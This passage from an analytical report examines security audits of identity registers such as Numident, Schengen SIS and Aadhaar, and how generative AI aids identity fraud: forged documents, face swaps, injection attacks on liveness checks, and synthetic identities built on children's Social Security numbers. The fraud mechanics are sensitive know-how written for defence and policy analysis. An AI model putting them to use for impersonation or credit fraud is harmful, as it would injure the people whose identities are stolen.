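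In a sworn account disclosed in June 2026, Jeremiah Schofield, who had worked at the agency for 25 years, said DOGE and the Department of Homeland Security had pressed it to mark living immigrants as dead. Blumenthal and Warren (2026), two Democratic senators, attached the account to a letter demanding answers. They write that the agency marked about 6,100 people as dead, which newspapers had partly reported in April 2025. Schofield says the department then sent a second list, with 2.7 million records. He refused to carry out the instruction, which the agency's lawyers had advised was illegal. The senators asked how much of the second list the agency acted on, which is unclear.

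According to Schofield, when the register lists someone as dead, their bank freezes their accounts and their benefits stop. Someone with permission to edit a register can therefore do serious harm without extracting any data. Borges alleges that in March 2025 the agency bypassed its normal approval process to create four user profiles with that permission for DOGE staff.

Congressional staff reached similar conclusions about other departments. According to Biometric Update's *Senate report warns of DOGE's sweeping violations of privacy safeguards*, a September 2025 Senate report drew on oversight visits and whistleblowers, and described armed guards, blacked-out windows and locked rooms around DOGE teams. Such secrecy makes misuse harder to rule out, though it isn't evidence that any occurred.

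### What the US auditors found

The inspector general's annual security audit is easier to rely on because it follows a fixed method and the agency accepted its recommendations. The accounting firm Ernst & Young conducted it, testing 22 systems at headquarters and controls at three regional offices. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Information Security Program and Practices* (2025) rates the program "Not Effective" overall, the same result as in each of the previous four years. An agency needs level 4 on a five-level scale to pass. The SSA reached level 4 in one of six functions, responding to incidents, and also did well in one narrower area, data protection and privacy.

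The auditors found that the agency had no complete and accurate inventory of its data, had not fully met the requirements for logging events, and had not finished authorizing some of its systems. They also told it to manage user accounts better. The published summary leaves out sensitive details and does not discuss DOGE, so it can't settle the dispute over the cloud copy. But it makes the agency's reassurances harder to accept, because without a complete inventory of its data, the agency would have trouble saying how many copies of Numident exist.

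Bisignano wrote in February 2026 that the security program was on track for level 4. The SSA Office of the Inspector General did not test that claim in the following weeks. It issued no information technology audits between October 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). A September 2026 audit examined the matching rules, but not the security, of the systems that check names and numbers against Numident.

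The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined a DOGE team at the Treasury. The Treasury's payment systems are not an identity register, but the audit shows how well a department controlled staff with unusually broad access. *Treasury Needs to Fully Implement Data Protection Controls* (2026) reports that the bureau that runs the payments had fully implemented only five of the 14 controls GAO checked.

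### Europe, India and Britain

The Schengen Information System is a watch list that police and border guards across Europe use to look up wanted people and stolen property. It is much narrower than a population register. About 1.7 million of its roughly 93 million records concern people, according to Engadget's *The EU's border security software is reportedly full of holes*. The agency eu-LISA manages the system. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU bodies handle personal data, audited it in Strasbourg on December 5 and 6, 2023, and covers the visit in *Schengen Information System (SIS) at eu-LISA* (2025).

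Bloomberg's *EU Border Software Vulnerable to Hacks, Confidential Reports Warn* (2025) brought the findings wide attention in July 2025. The auditors had found thousands of security problems they rated "high" and too many accounts with administrator access. Bloomberg found no evidence that anyone had accessed or stolen the data. Agence Europe's *Schengen Information System* adds that the auditors criticized eu-LISA for not informing its management board.

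eu-LISA's *2025 Year in Review* puts the agency's overall rate of implementing audit recommendations at 98%. That is encouraging, although a rate across all its audits does not show how many of the Schengen flaws are still open. More recent audits have looked at its neighbors. eu-LISA's *DPO Annual Work Report 2025* lists one of the EU's visa database in 2024 and one of Eurodac, which holds asylum seekers' fingerprints, in 2025.

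India's Comptroller and Auditor General, the national auditor, examined the authority that runs Aadhaar and presented the results to parliament in 2022. Apart from duplicate enrolments, the audit's main security criticisms concerned the banks, phone companies and agencies that check their customers against Aadhaar. The authority had not made sure that these partners' software could not store residents' personal information. It had told them to keep Aadhaar numbers in a separate encrypted vault, but it had no system of its own for checking that they did and relied largely on their reports. It also had no policy for archiving data.

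Britain's One Login is a single account for proving one's identity to government services. Public evidence about its security is limited, and much of it comes from the trade magazine Computer Weekly rather than a published audit. The magazine reported in 2025 that testers hired to simulate an attack had compromised privileged access without the monitoring tools detecting it. It also reported a whistleblower's claim that staff were administering the system from devices that broke security rules. The service later lost its certification under the government's digital identity standard after a supplier let its own certification lapse. The government defended One Login's security.

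### Which of these failures AI makes worse

Several of these reviews describe gaps in the logging or monitoring of access. Borges's letter alleges that some DOGE profiles at the SSA used an equipment PIN, which identifies a machine rather than a person, so the record might not show who had viewed the data. The Cloudflare links left the agency with no record of access. In Britain, the simulated attack got past the monitoring.

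AI probably does little to help anyone find or use gaps of this kind, though this is an inference. Someone who controls a copy of the whole database can duplicate it with ordinary tools. At the pace of the Danish theft, collecting 450 million records would take more than 500 days, but directly copying a file that size takes hours. AI matters more to the defenders. Bisignano lists analysis of users' behavior among the agency's controls, but software can flag unusual behavior only if somebody has recorded it.

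AI could help attackers exploit excessive privileges, as it has already helped the attacker in Mexico look for passwords and keys. An intruder who enters a network through an account with few privileges has to find one with more, and a larger number of administrator accounts shortens the search. The EU auditors called the surplus of such accounts "an avoidable weakness that could be exploited by internal attackers". It would also help an outside attacker using AI to find them, although nobody has documented this happening to the Schengen system or the SSA.

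An insider who already has access privileges doesn't need AI to misuse data. GAO's preliminary findings show that one DOGE employee could view, copy and print data in three Treasury payment systems. The employee was also mistakenly given temporary permission to create, change and delete data in one of them. The auditors found no sign of changes, but did find that an employee had sent unencrypted payment information to another agency's DOGE team without approval. The Treasury bureau had not set up its security tools to block this.

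The evidence that AI makes things worse is strongest for late patching. In Mexico, an attacker relying heavily on AI targeted known flaws in systems that the agencies had not updated. Patching delays in the Schengen system were much longer. Its contractor, Sopra Steria, took between eight months and five and a half years to fix problems, according to heise online's *EU border system SIS II with numerous security gaps*. The contract allowed two months from the release of a patch for serious flaws. Money was part of the reason for the delays. Information Security Buzz describes a dispute in which the contractor asked for an extra €19,000 for one fix, less than 4% of what eu-LISA was already paying it each month.

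AI systems improve a great deal in five and a half years, so a flaw that was too much trouble for most criminals when the auditors first noted it may be easy for an AI agent to exploit by the time somebody fixes it. Applying this to the Schengen system is an inference, since nobody has published a test of AI agents against it. The system's separation from the internet has also protected it, but Engadget reports that the EU plans to connect it to the Entry/Exit System for travelers, which will be online.

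AI can make a partner's security weakness more profitable even when AI did not find it, as in the Danish theft. The audits show how common weak partners are. Information Security Buzz reported that 69 people who were not EU employees had access to the Schengen system without proper clearance. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Report Finds SSA Could Improve the Administration of its Programs* (2026) notes that the SSA has more than 3,400 agreements to receive data from outside parties such as prisons and the tax service. Incoming data is less dangerous than outgoing data, but each agreement usually means that another organization holds files about the same people. An attacker would once have needed months to find the least secure of thousands of organizations. An AI agent could plausibly do much of that work cheaply, but none of these reviews documents a case of it.

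The last weakness is old data, where the effect of AI is mostly inferred. A Numident copy on a thumb drive, if it exists, needs no AI to read because it is already a database. AI matters more for loose files, such as old backups and email attachments, because language models can sort through them with little effort. The nearest documented example is the Mexican attacker's use of AI to read server data. Encryption still helps, since AI would not open the March 3 email attachment for someone without the password unless the password were easy to guess.

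A March 2025 court order required the DOGE team to delete the personal data it had obtained, but the SSA cannot say what is on the Cloudflare server or remove it. Not copying data is more reliable than trying to delete it later, and the SSA's risk assessment recommended against copying Numident in June 2025. Developers normally test on sanitized data. If the team had done so, the weak monitoring and broad privileges in its cloud environment would not have exposed anyone's records.

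## Impersonating real people with stolen records

A thief with a copy of Numident or the CPR makes money from it only when an organization accepts the data as proof of identity, often without meeting the applicant. Remote identity checks have become a standard requirement for banking, government benefits and border control, according to *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026). A stolen record gets an impostor through part of such a check, and generative AI can help with much of the rest.

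### The steps of a remote identity check

The applicant usually fills in a form, photographs an identity document and takes a selfie or short video. The video often includes a liveness check, a test of whether a living person is in front of the camera. Software then compares the face in the selfie with the portrait on the document.

| Step | What a register leak supplies | What generative AI supplies |
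|---|---|---|
| Data fields | The correct answers | Little that the impostor needs |
| Document image | The text that belongs on the document | A forged document, or a real one with the text or portrait changed |
| Selfie or video | Nothing | A moving face made from a photograph |
| Comparison of faces | Nothing, unless the register holds photographs | A selfie or a portrait made to match the other |

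Some organizations check the form against official records, which doesn't stop an impostor who copied the answers from those records. But neither the CPR nor Numident holds photographs, so the thief has to find a photo elsewhere. Jens Myrup Pedersen, a professor of cybersecurity at Aarhus University, warned after the Danish breach that criminals could combine the stolen details with publicly available information or pictures (B.T., *Oplysninger fra CPR-registret kan bruges til målrettet phishing*, 2026).

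### Forged documents

The survey *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026) describes two ways that fake documents can enter an identity check. In a presentation attack, the impostor holds a forged card, a printout or a screen up to the camera. An injection attack bypasses the camera. Many detectors look for traces left by printing and photographing a fake, such as ink dots or the ripple pattern of a screen, which an injected image doesn't have.

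Das and colleagues report that an underground site called OnlyFake sold fake passports and driver's licenses for about $15 each, and that its operator pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000 of them. If a successful attempt brings in $500, the illustrative figure used earlier, a thief paying $15 per attempt needs 3% of attempts to succeed just to break even, so these forgeries suit thieves who have already picked out promising victims. Thieves could spend less by making the images themselves with an AI model, if the results were good enough.

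It isn't clear how much AI these services use. Das and colleagues describe OnlyFake's documents as AI-generated. Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, suspects that the site mostly filled in ready-made templates and used AI for details such as portraits and signatures. Files from VerifTools, a similar service, contained traces of ordinary image-editing software.

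Vinogradov also tested image models without any special training, including Stable Diffusion, Flux, Qwen and Google's Nano Banana. When the models drew identity documents from a written description, they garbled the text, made the cards look too clean and put bears on California driver's licenses. Vinogradov then gave the models existing material, including privately owned identity documents and plastic cards with a generic hologram stuck on, and had them place a document in a realistic scene, replace the portrait or add text. The results were better, but the models smoothed away fine security patterns, sometimes in parts of the card they had not been told to change. Portraits meant to look laser-engraved looked like gray digital photos.

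Vinogradov alone judged the fakes, using manual document forensics, and the study gives examples without counting how often each model failed. It did not test the fakes against a working identity check. It concludes that the models can imitate a document's general appearance but not the physical detail that experts examine, so they pose a limited threat to checks that look at that detail. But a blurred or badly lit photo can hide the same flaws, and some checks don't look for them. Image models may also have improved since these tests.

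A register supplies names, birth dates and identity numbers, so the most useful edit for someone with its data is to a document's text. Das and colleagues counted how often AI models rendered such text correctly in 200 attempts, and found that they did so in 98% of English fields, 12% of Chinese fields and 6% of Bengali fields. Lettering errors therefore give English-language licenses almost no protection against forgery, but they still give many Asian documents some protection until the models can render their scripts.

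### How well detectors catch the fakes

To test detection, Das and colleagues made 140 fake cards by reconstructing publicly available layouts and replacing the text and faces with generative editing. They printed the cards on plastic and photographed them with four devices, producing 560 images of fakes, and added 136 images of genuine documents. They then tested how well nine publicly available detectors could distinguish the fakes from the genuine documents, with no prior exposure to the test images or attack templates. Four detectors were general-purpose AI models, tested on June 1, 2026, and the other five were more specialized. The table shows all four general-purpose models and two of the specialized detectors.

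| Detector | Fakes accepted | Genuine documents rejected | Genuine documents rejected when only 1% of fakes get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 17.6% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.7% | 2.9% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 37.1% | 5.9% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 37.1% | 0% | 93.5% |
| Sunlight (a competition entry) | 25.0% | 61.8% | 94.1% |
| EdgeDoc (built for injected documents) | 30.7% | 76.5% | 97.8% |

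Stricter settings catch more fakes but turn away more honest applicants. When the researchers tightened each detector until only 1% of fakes got through, all nine rejected more than 70% of genuine documents, a rate no bank could accept. At the normal settings, even the best result gives an impostor who tries several banks good odds. If five banks each accepted 24% of fakes and made independent errors, the chance of at least one accepting a given forgery would be 1 − 0.76⁵, or about 75%.

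Banks have other defenses, and the test leaves out the commercial detectors that many buy. In competitions, systems trained on large private document collections have done much better than those trained on public data. By December, the general-purpose models in the test were no longer the newest. However, the test used printed cards, which carry physical traces that injected images lack.

Detectors do worst on forgeries unlike the ones they were trained on. In the 2025 DeepID Challenge, 26 teams looked for digitally altered identity documents, partly in a private set of 20,000 real ones. Standard forensic tools did little better than chance on swapped faces. No team could reliably find carefully blended changes to small text fields, the kind of edit a forger would make to put stolen register data on a document.

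Privacy law keeps researchers from sharing real documents, so they test fraud detectors on artificial ones. In *IDSPACE*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that detectors could give different verdicts on a real document and an artificial copy with the same details. A good score on artificial documents may therefore mean little in practice. Their software adjusts artificial documents until detectors treat them more like real ones. With as few as two real samples, it improved agreement by 15 to 45% over earlier methods. This makes the tests more trustworthy, but it does not by itself make a detector good at spotting new kinds of forgery.

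Another approach is to look for repetition. Researchers cited by Das and colleagues trained a model on US identity cards only, then used it to group similar images among 20,448 Canadian ones. The groups revealed 276 cases of fraud, 222 of which existing detectors had missed. Forgers reuse templates when they work in bulk, so this is a promising defense against the mass fraud that AI makes cheaper. But a company has to hold a large collection of people's identity documents to use it.

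### Faking the face

If the document shows the victim's face, the impostor's selfie has to show it too. A face swap puts one person's face onto a picture or video of another while keeping the second person's pose, movements and surroundings. According to *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, the software separates the features that identify a person from everything else in the image and replaces them with the victim's. An impostor can combine this with an injection attack, which feeds the identity check the altered video instead of the camera's.

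*Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* cites research in which a face animated from a single photo got past representative commercial liveness systems. The same method also works on people. In one widely reported case, a company transferred $25 million after a video call with a fake version of its chief financial officer.

Many liveness checks ask users to do something unexpected, such as make a gesture, because face-swap software struggles with unusual poses and with objects that cover part of the face. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) tested this defense in 108 live sessions with six participants, who used two real-time face-swap tools to impersonate 24 people. Random gestures improved detection overall, but the benefit of each kind depended on the attack. The fakes also took longer than real users to satisfy the check, which gives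 defenders another signal. Six participants are too few to settle which gestures work best, and faster hardware would probably shorten the delay.

*When AI Meets Wall Street* argues that checks should stop relying on challenges like these and instead verify where the video came from, so that software cannot pass off its output as the camera's. This would address injection attacks directly, but it would not stop someone from holding a forged card up to a real camera. European rules have begun to treat injection as a separate problem. The standard for identity proofing, ETSI TS 119 461, requires independent testing of how well a system detects injected faces.

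An impostor may not need a fake selfie. If the forged document combines the victim's details with the impostor's own portrait, a genuine selfie will pass the liveness check and match the document. The comparison proves only that the selfie and the document show the same person. To catch this, the checker needs a portrait that the impostor could not have altered. Many passports and ID cards store one on a chip protected by cryptography, but Das and colleagues note that reading the chip takes suitable equipment and doesn't fit many remote checks.

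The state's own copy of the photo would also work if the state lets banks query it. Doing so would open a face database to many more parties, so the system should only confirm a match, as the United Nations guidelines recommend for other details, and never return the photo.

### The IDScan breach

Forgers have less work to do when they can steal pictures of genuine documents. On September 1, Krebs (2026) reported in *FBI Probes Service Selling 153M+ Drivers Licenses* that a new dark-web service, Nexus, was selling scans of identity documents from the United States and Canada. It advertised more than 153 million driver's licenses, over 10 million identification cards and more than 3 million travel documents. Some people's records, including Krebs's, held images of the front and back of the license in ordinary, infrared and ultraviolet light.

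Krebs traced the scans by comparing their timestamps with people's movements. He and his mother had handed over their licenses together at a Hertz counter in June 2025, and their scans were seconds apart. The security researcher Zach Edwards had shown a license at a Las Vegas marijuana dispensary whose owner had an agreement with IDScan, a Louisiana company that checks documents for car rental firms, dispensaries and banks. IDScan then confirmed a breach. Smalley (2026) reports in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans* that the company's notice included an instruction for search engines not to list the page.

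IDScan's estimate of the number of people affected is far lower than the 153 million license scans on sale. *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the company gave the Illinois attorney general a preliminary estimate of 13 to 15 million people in a September 17 filing. *IDScan Breach Filing* (Gonzales, 2026) reports a filing that lists 13 million. One person can have many scans, but 153 million scans spread over 15 million people would be about ten each, which seems high for people who rent a car now and then.

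Krebs's own search also suggests that IDScan's figure of 15 million people is too low. The United States has roughly 240 million licensed drivers, so 15 million would be about one in sixteen. At that rate, Krebs should have found about one match among the dozen or more friends and relatives he asked for permission to search. He found nine. The group was not a random sample, and people who travel and rent cars are more likely to be in the data, but that alone seems unlikely to explain nine matches. IDScan has not said how it reached its estimate, and it acknowledged that it had not seen all the stolen data because full access required payment. The sellers' number is probably closer to the true number of scans, and the number of people probably lies between the two figures.

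IDScan says the intruders had access from April 1 to September 2, 2026, but they were selling a scan from June 2025. Either they got in earlier, as they claimed, or the company still had the scan ten months later. Whittaker explains that IDScan keeps uploaded scans in its cloud to verify later ones. Smalley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers warn ID verification companies to bolster security after September hack* that Krebs has found more than two dozen identity verification companies that also store scanned documents, often by default, and that their customers often have to pay extra to prevent it. In November six members of Congress wrote to several of these companies asking them to limit what they collect, share and store. Canada's privacy commissioner is investigating IDScan's security and its notices to victims.

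None of these scans came from a state register, but each combines the portrait, layout and correct text, which a register leak does not. If an impostor submits a scan as an injected image, a detector that looks for signs of forgery will find none, because the document is real. The check then has to rely on the selfie, and the scan also supplies a photo of the victim that could be used to fake one. The infrared and ultraviolet images matter less here because phone cameras don't record them, but they could help someone counterfeit a card for in-person scanners.

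### Why an ID number no longer proves identity

A question is useful as a test of identity only if impostors are less likely than the real person to answer it. The strength of a correct answer is

P(correct answer, given the real person) ÷ P(correct answer, given an impostor).

If 99% of real people and 1% of impostors can give the right CPR number, a correct answer multiplies the odds that the caller is genuine by 99. The September theft covered about 80% of the Danish register. If every impostor had a copy, a correct answer would multiply the odds by only about 1.2 (0.99 ÷ 0.80), making the question almost useless. Asking for the address as well would add very little, because the same file contains both.

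B.T.'s *Styrelse opfordrer til øget kontrol efter CPR-sag* (2026) lists other ways the Danish agency for civil protection suggests verifying identity, including MitID, a one-time code sent to a phone number or email address already on file, and questions about the person's dealings with the organization, such as a customer number. For especially sensitive financial or security changes, the agency recommends asking people to come in person with identification.

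A one-time code sent to the phone number already on file gives no protection if an impostor can first change that number by calling customer service and reciting a CPR number. Pedersen, the Aarhus professor, thinks that a name, address and CPR number should not be enough to take out a loan, but that they would probably do much to convince a police officer or a ticket inspector.

The stolen data can still be used to trick the real person into passing the check. Pedersen expects phishing messages that look official because they contain the recipient's CPR number or birthday. MitID cannot protect people who approve a login because they believe such a message.

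### Fraud figures and the missing link to leaks

Figures on identity fraud come from very different kinds of sources. Das and colleagues cite more than 22,000 complaints of AI-related cybercrime in 2025, with losses above $800 million, or about $36,000 per complaint. For all US identity fraud in 2024, they cite about $27 billion in losses across 18 million victims, or about $1,500 per victim. The AI figure counts only complaints, so it misses people who never complained or never realized that AI was involved. It also includes AI-related crime that has nothing to do with stolen identities. The figure for all identity fraud can only be an estimate, because most victims of small frauds don't file a report.

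Reports from banks suggest a different scale of identity fraud. The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network received about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in fiscal year 2023, and Xie and colleagues estimate that about 1.75 million of them were related to identity fraud. These reports record suspicions rather than proven crimes, and they don't show how many cases involved AI. Surveys backed by vendors are even weaker evidence. One by Forrester and Experian, which sells identity checks, measured opinion rather than fraud. It found that 69% of organizations in India considered their identity checks inadequate against AI-generated documents.

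None of these figures shows how much fraud began with a leaked register. The closest documented link is the Mexican attacker's system for forging tax certificates, and it isn't known whether anyone used the certificates to commit fraud.

Danish officials said on October 6 that they did not know what the thieves wanted the data for, although digital fraud was the obvious suspicion (B.T., *Det er fortsat uvist hvem der står bag i CPR-sag*, 2026). In November, police charged an 18-year-old with unlawfully obtaining the 11,000 CPR numbers in the second breach. Frølich's *Efter nyt CPR-læk* (2026) mentions no fraud charge, but police had only just seized the computers and phone.

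After the breach, the number of Danes with a credit warning rose within a week from just under 250,000 to about 970,000, according to B.T.'s *Over 700.000 danskere har oprettet kreditadvarsel efter CPR-læk* (2026). A credit warning is a mark in the CPR warning lenders to be careful about credit in that person's name. The warnings work through the same central register that leaked, and one mark can reach every lender that checks it. If the warnings prevent fraud, they will also make the damage from the breach harder to measure.

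Tracing a fraud to a particular leak is difficult because a correct CPR number looks the same wherever the impostor got it. Fraud from the September theft should be easier to trace because the mistake in the thief's program left people born in 1977 out of the stolen file. If identity fraud rises among Danes born in 1976 and 1978 but not among those born in 1977, the theft would be the most likely cause. Danish police and banks could make this comparison using their own case files.

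## Synthetic identities and false enrolment

A fraudster creates a synthetic identity by attaching an invented name and birth date to a real identity number. Impersonation often ends when the real person discovers a debt they never took on, but here the lender's customer does not exist, so nobody is in a position to discover the debt. According to the Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019), this fraud is more common in the United States than elsewhere, because American companies identify people largely by fixed details such as the Social Security number.

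### How a fake person gets a credit history

The Social Security number in a synthetic identity typically belongs to someone unlikely to check their credit record, such as a child, an elderly person or a homeless person. The Federal Reserve's example is a synthetic identity named Sam, a married 30-year-old copywriter whose number came from a data breach and belongs to a five-year-old. A copy of Numident would be more useful for creating these identities than most breached data, because it includes each number holder's date of birth and so shows which numbers belong to children.

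Until June 2011, the first three digits of a Social Security number showed where it came from, so a bank could notice one that didn't fit the applicant's background. The Social Security Administration then began assigning numbers at random. ID Analytics, a fraud-detection company, estimated that nearly 40% of synthetic identities use a randomized number. Random numbers are harder to guess than Denmark's, but a bank can infer less from them.

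The fraudster next applies for credit. The lender checks with a credit bureau, a company that records people's borrowing, and usually refuses because the bureau has no record of the applicant. But the inquiry makes the bureau open a file, which serves as evidence that the person exists. The fraudster keeps applying until some lender, often a high-risk one, approves the application. The bureau treats the first person to use a number as its owner, so the real owner may have to prove their identity when they eventually apply for credit.

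A fraudster with a synthetic identity borrows small amounts and repays them on time. Nearly half of synthetic identities also involve "piggybacking", in which someone with good credit adds the fake person to their account for money. Woolf, in *Shining a Light on Synthetic Identity Fraud*, puts the time from first credit to default at six to 18 months. Woolf runs FiVerity, which sells fraud detection. In its data, the typical fake customer has a credit score of 742, above the national average. Eventually the fraudster spends up to every credit limit and disappears. Some first claim to be victims of identity theft, get the charges removed and spend the credit again.

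### What AI can automate

The Federal Reserve's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Increases Synthetic Identity Fraud Threats* covers most of these steps. Software can recombine stolen details to create many fake applicants, apply to several banks at once and change the details after a refusal. For example, a bank is unlikely to lend to a 70-year-old whose credit history began last month, so the software can lower the applicant's age. AI can also produce supporting pay stubs and utility bills. The Boston Fed's *Gen AI is ramping up the threat of synthetic identity fraud* (2025) adds that AI can invent records for the fake person's parents.

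AI can't shorten the months of repayments that build a fake identity's credit, though it lets one person manage more identities. Saving labor probably matters less here than in mass phishing, because each success is worth so much. The consulting firm Auriemma put the average loss at $15,000 per fake customer in 2016. At that value, a fraudster who succeeded with one identity in ten could spend $1,500 on each and break even, which pays for a lot of manual work. AI would help more by raising the success rate, if its applications and documents are more convincing than the ones people make.

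The evidence that criminals already use AI this way is weaker than the warnings suggest. In a June 2026 study by the research firm Datos Insights and Mitek, which sells identity checks, four in ten financial institutions said they were seeing more attacks tied to AI, CFO Dive reports. These answers are impressions, and a bank often can't tell whether AI wrote an application. Das and colleagues list a 2025 demonstration in Bengaluru in which an AI model produced highly realistic copies of Aadhaar cards. The demonstration shows that the tool exists, but not how often fraudsters use it.

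A surge in synthetic identity fraud caused by generative AI should appear in the loss figures, but so far none does. Biometric Update's *Report finds synthetic identity fraud becoming biggest fraud threat in 2026* gives the same study's estimate of US losses on unsecured credit, which rose from $1.8 billion in 2020 to $2.94 billion in 2025, or about 10% a year. The study's forecast for 2026, just over $3.1 billion, implies growth of about 5%. The credit bureau TransUnion measures how much credit suspected synthetic identities can draw on. This amount grew 63% in the three years to the end of 2023, or about 18% a year, and TransUnion's *What is synthetic identity fraud* puts growth in 2024 at 3%.

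These series count only detected fakes, so better fakes would make the problem look smaller than it is. Claims that criminals use AI predate today's tools. In 2021, FiVerity said that fraudsters fed approved and rejected applications into AI systems to learn where banks set their thresholds.

### Where the $35 billion comes from

Both Federal Reserve publications on generative AI cite FiVerity's estimate that losses from synthetic identities reached $35 billion in 2023. FiVerity offers its *2024 Identity Fraud Report* (2024) through a download form, on a page that does not describe a method. FiVerity (2021) based its previous estimate, $20 billion for 2020, on "insights" from its Cyber Fraud Network, which tracks confirmed fake profiles across the financial industry, but published no formula with the announcement.

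FiVerity's *New report reveals $20 billion lost to synthetic identity fraud* describes the 2020 figure as a 33% increase on 2018, which implies about $15 billion for 2018. Its footnotes cite Auriemma's estimate of $6 billion for 2016 and the research firm Javelin. The rise from $6 billion to $35 billion therefore seems to combine estimates that different companies made in different ways, and some of the growth may come from the change in method.

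Auriemma's $6 billion estimate is the easiest to reconstruct. Frank on Fraud's *Synthetic Identity Fraud Losses Are $6 Billion Annually* reports that the firm attributed 5% of charged-off accounts (those the lender has given up collecting on) and up to 20% of credit losses to synthetic identities. At $15,000 each, $6 billion is 400,000 accounts. The estimate would be higher if it included store cards and auto loans. But it depends on identifying which defaulters were fake, and Auriemma's Ira Goldman conceded that they are extremely difficult to tell apart from real customers in financial hardship.

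Das and colleagues give $35 billion as an annual global total, but that figure presumably covers only the US payments system, as FiVerity's earlier estimate from 2020 did.

Lenders do have a reason to undercount. The Federal Reserve's *What's Hiding in Your Portfolio* explains that they often write off a fake customer as an ordinary bad debt and never reclassify the loss. Even so, $35 billion is hard to fit with the other evidence. TransUnion found that suspected synthetic identities had access to $3.1 billion of credit at the end of 2023, across credit cards, store cards, auto loans and unsecured personal loans. Suppose fraudsters emptied all those accounts twice a year and overspent each limit by 50%, the top of FiVerity's range. The annual loss would be

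$3.1 billion × 2 × 1.5 = $9.3 billion.

The other $26 billion would have to come from synthetic identities that TransUnion missed or from other targets, such as deposit accounts and government benefits. The Federal Reserve also puts reported 2024 losses from all new-account fraud, including accounts opened with stolen identities, at $6.2 billion. Another vendor, Socure, forecast $5 billion in synthetic fraud for 2024. According to Biometric Update's *Synthetic identity fraud to hit $5B in two years*, that forecast is based partly on an assumed share of 1 to 3%. None of these numbers is solid, but a US total in the single-digit billions fits them much better than $35 billion.

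### False people inside the register

None of this changes the register. The lender and credit bureau have files on Sam, but in Numident the number still belongs to the five-year-old. A false entry in a register is more useful to a fraudster than a credit file, because the state will then issue genuine documents in the name of a person who does not exist.

The best-documented cases involve Russian spies. In August 2005, lawyers in Lima applied to add a woman called Maria Adela Kuhfeldt Rivera to Peru's national citizen database, using a birth certificate from the nearby town of Callao. Bellingcat's *Socialite, Widow, Jeweller, Spy* (2022) identifies the woman as an officer of the GRU, Russian military intelligence. Because the certificate came from a different office than the one that ran the database, the application's success depended on whether anybody checked with Callao.

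Russian intelligence officers in Brazil had authentic birth certificates. One of them, Artem Shmyrev, lived in Rio de Janeiro as Gerhard Daniel Campos Wittich and had a Brazilian passport, according to a New York Times investigation reprinted in the NZ Herald. NDTV's *Russian Spy Agency Might Have Planted Brazilian Birth Records 30 Years Ago* reports that the births were recorded in old registry books and that forensic analysis found no tampering. Soviet agents may have planted the records decades before anyone used them. Weak registration rules are another possible explanation. The Ukrainian World Congress, an advocacy group, notes in its summary of the investigation that the word of two people is enough to register a rural birth in Brazil.

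Brazilian investigators found their first lead by interviewing the family of a supposed mother, who had never had a child. They then looked for adults who had appeared late in life with a birth certificate and quickly collected every other document. *How Russia used Brazil as a spy factory for global espionage* (Rogin, 2025) describes a three-year search through millions of records that produced nine names. The work was slowed because Brazil had digitized only part of its records. Software could search fully digitized records much faster, though it would also flag honest people, such as those who grew up abroad and came home.

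AI had no reported role in planting these entries. It could make supporting documents easier to forge, but an official who checks a certificate against the issuing office's records would still catch an invented birth. That check fails when the false entry is already in those records, as it was in Brazil.

### Searching for duplicates

Enrolling the same person twice is a more ordinary problem. Someone with two entries can collect two sets of benefits. Aadhaar guards against this with deduplication, which compares each new applicant's biometrics with those of everyone already enrolled.

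The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India* describes how the authority checks for duplicate enrolments. Software first compares names and other personal details, then fingerprints and irises. If one of three matching systems reports a duplicate, another checks it, and a person can review the case before the authority rejects the applicant.

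Let f be the chance that one comparison falsely matches two different people, and N the number of people already enrolled. If the comparisons are independent, the newcomer avoids a false match in all of them with probability (1 − f)^N, so the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^N.

With f at one in a billion, the risk grows with the register as follows.

| People already enrolled (N) | Chance of at least one false match | Cases for review per million newcomers |
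|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 10 million | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 100 million | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 1.3 billion | 73% | 730,000 |

If each review took five minutes (an illustrative assumption), 95,000 reviews would take about 7,900 hours, or a year's work for four or five people. That is manageable, but with a database the size of Aadhaar's, the same software would send most new applicants to a reviewer.

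Aadhaar's matching must therefore be far more accurate than one in a billion. By March 2019 the authority had issued about 1.11 billion numbers after automatic deduplication and 8.9 million after manual deduplication, so reviewers had cleared about 0.8% of the total. The average applicant was checked against about 560 million people, half the register's final size. Dividing 0.8% by 560 million gives an f of about 1.4 in 100 billion, some 70 times lower than in the table. The estimate is rough because some manual cases may have involved poor scans, and the count leaves out people whom the system wrongly rejected and nobody later cleared. Scanning ten fingers and two irises makes such accuracy possible.

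Stricter matching makes the software miss more real duplicates. The auditor found that the authority had canceled nearly 475,000 duplicate numbers by November 2019, an average of at least 145 a day since 2010. At the Bengaluru office, residents reported 5,388 cases over five years. In some cases, the authority had also given different residents there numbers tied to the same biometric data, which could let one person pass as another. The auditor could not get comparable figures for the other regional offices.

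The authority told the auditor that its biometric deduplication was 99.9% accurate, and somewhat less accurate for people with poor biometrics. If that means the system misses one duplicate in a thousand, 475,000 missed duplicates would imply 475 million attempts to enroll twice, which isn't credible in a country with about 1.3 billion numbers. Either the system did much worse for some people, or many duplicates never went through a biometric check. The authority had issued about 115 million numbers to children under five without a biometric check. The duplicates are still rare, at roughly one in 2,600 numbers.

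Deduplication also can't establish that a name is true. Somebody who enrolls once under an invented name will match no existing record and pass. AI could make this weakness more serious if a register accepted photos that applicants uploaded from home, because one person could enroll many times with a different generated face each time. Aadhaar makes that much harder by scanning fingerprints and irises at enrollment.

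### Confirming that a person exists

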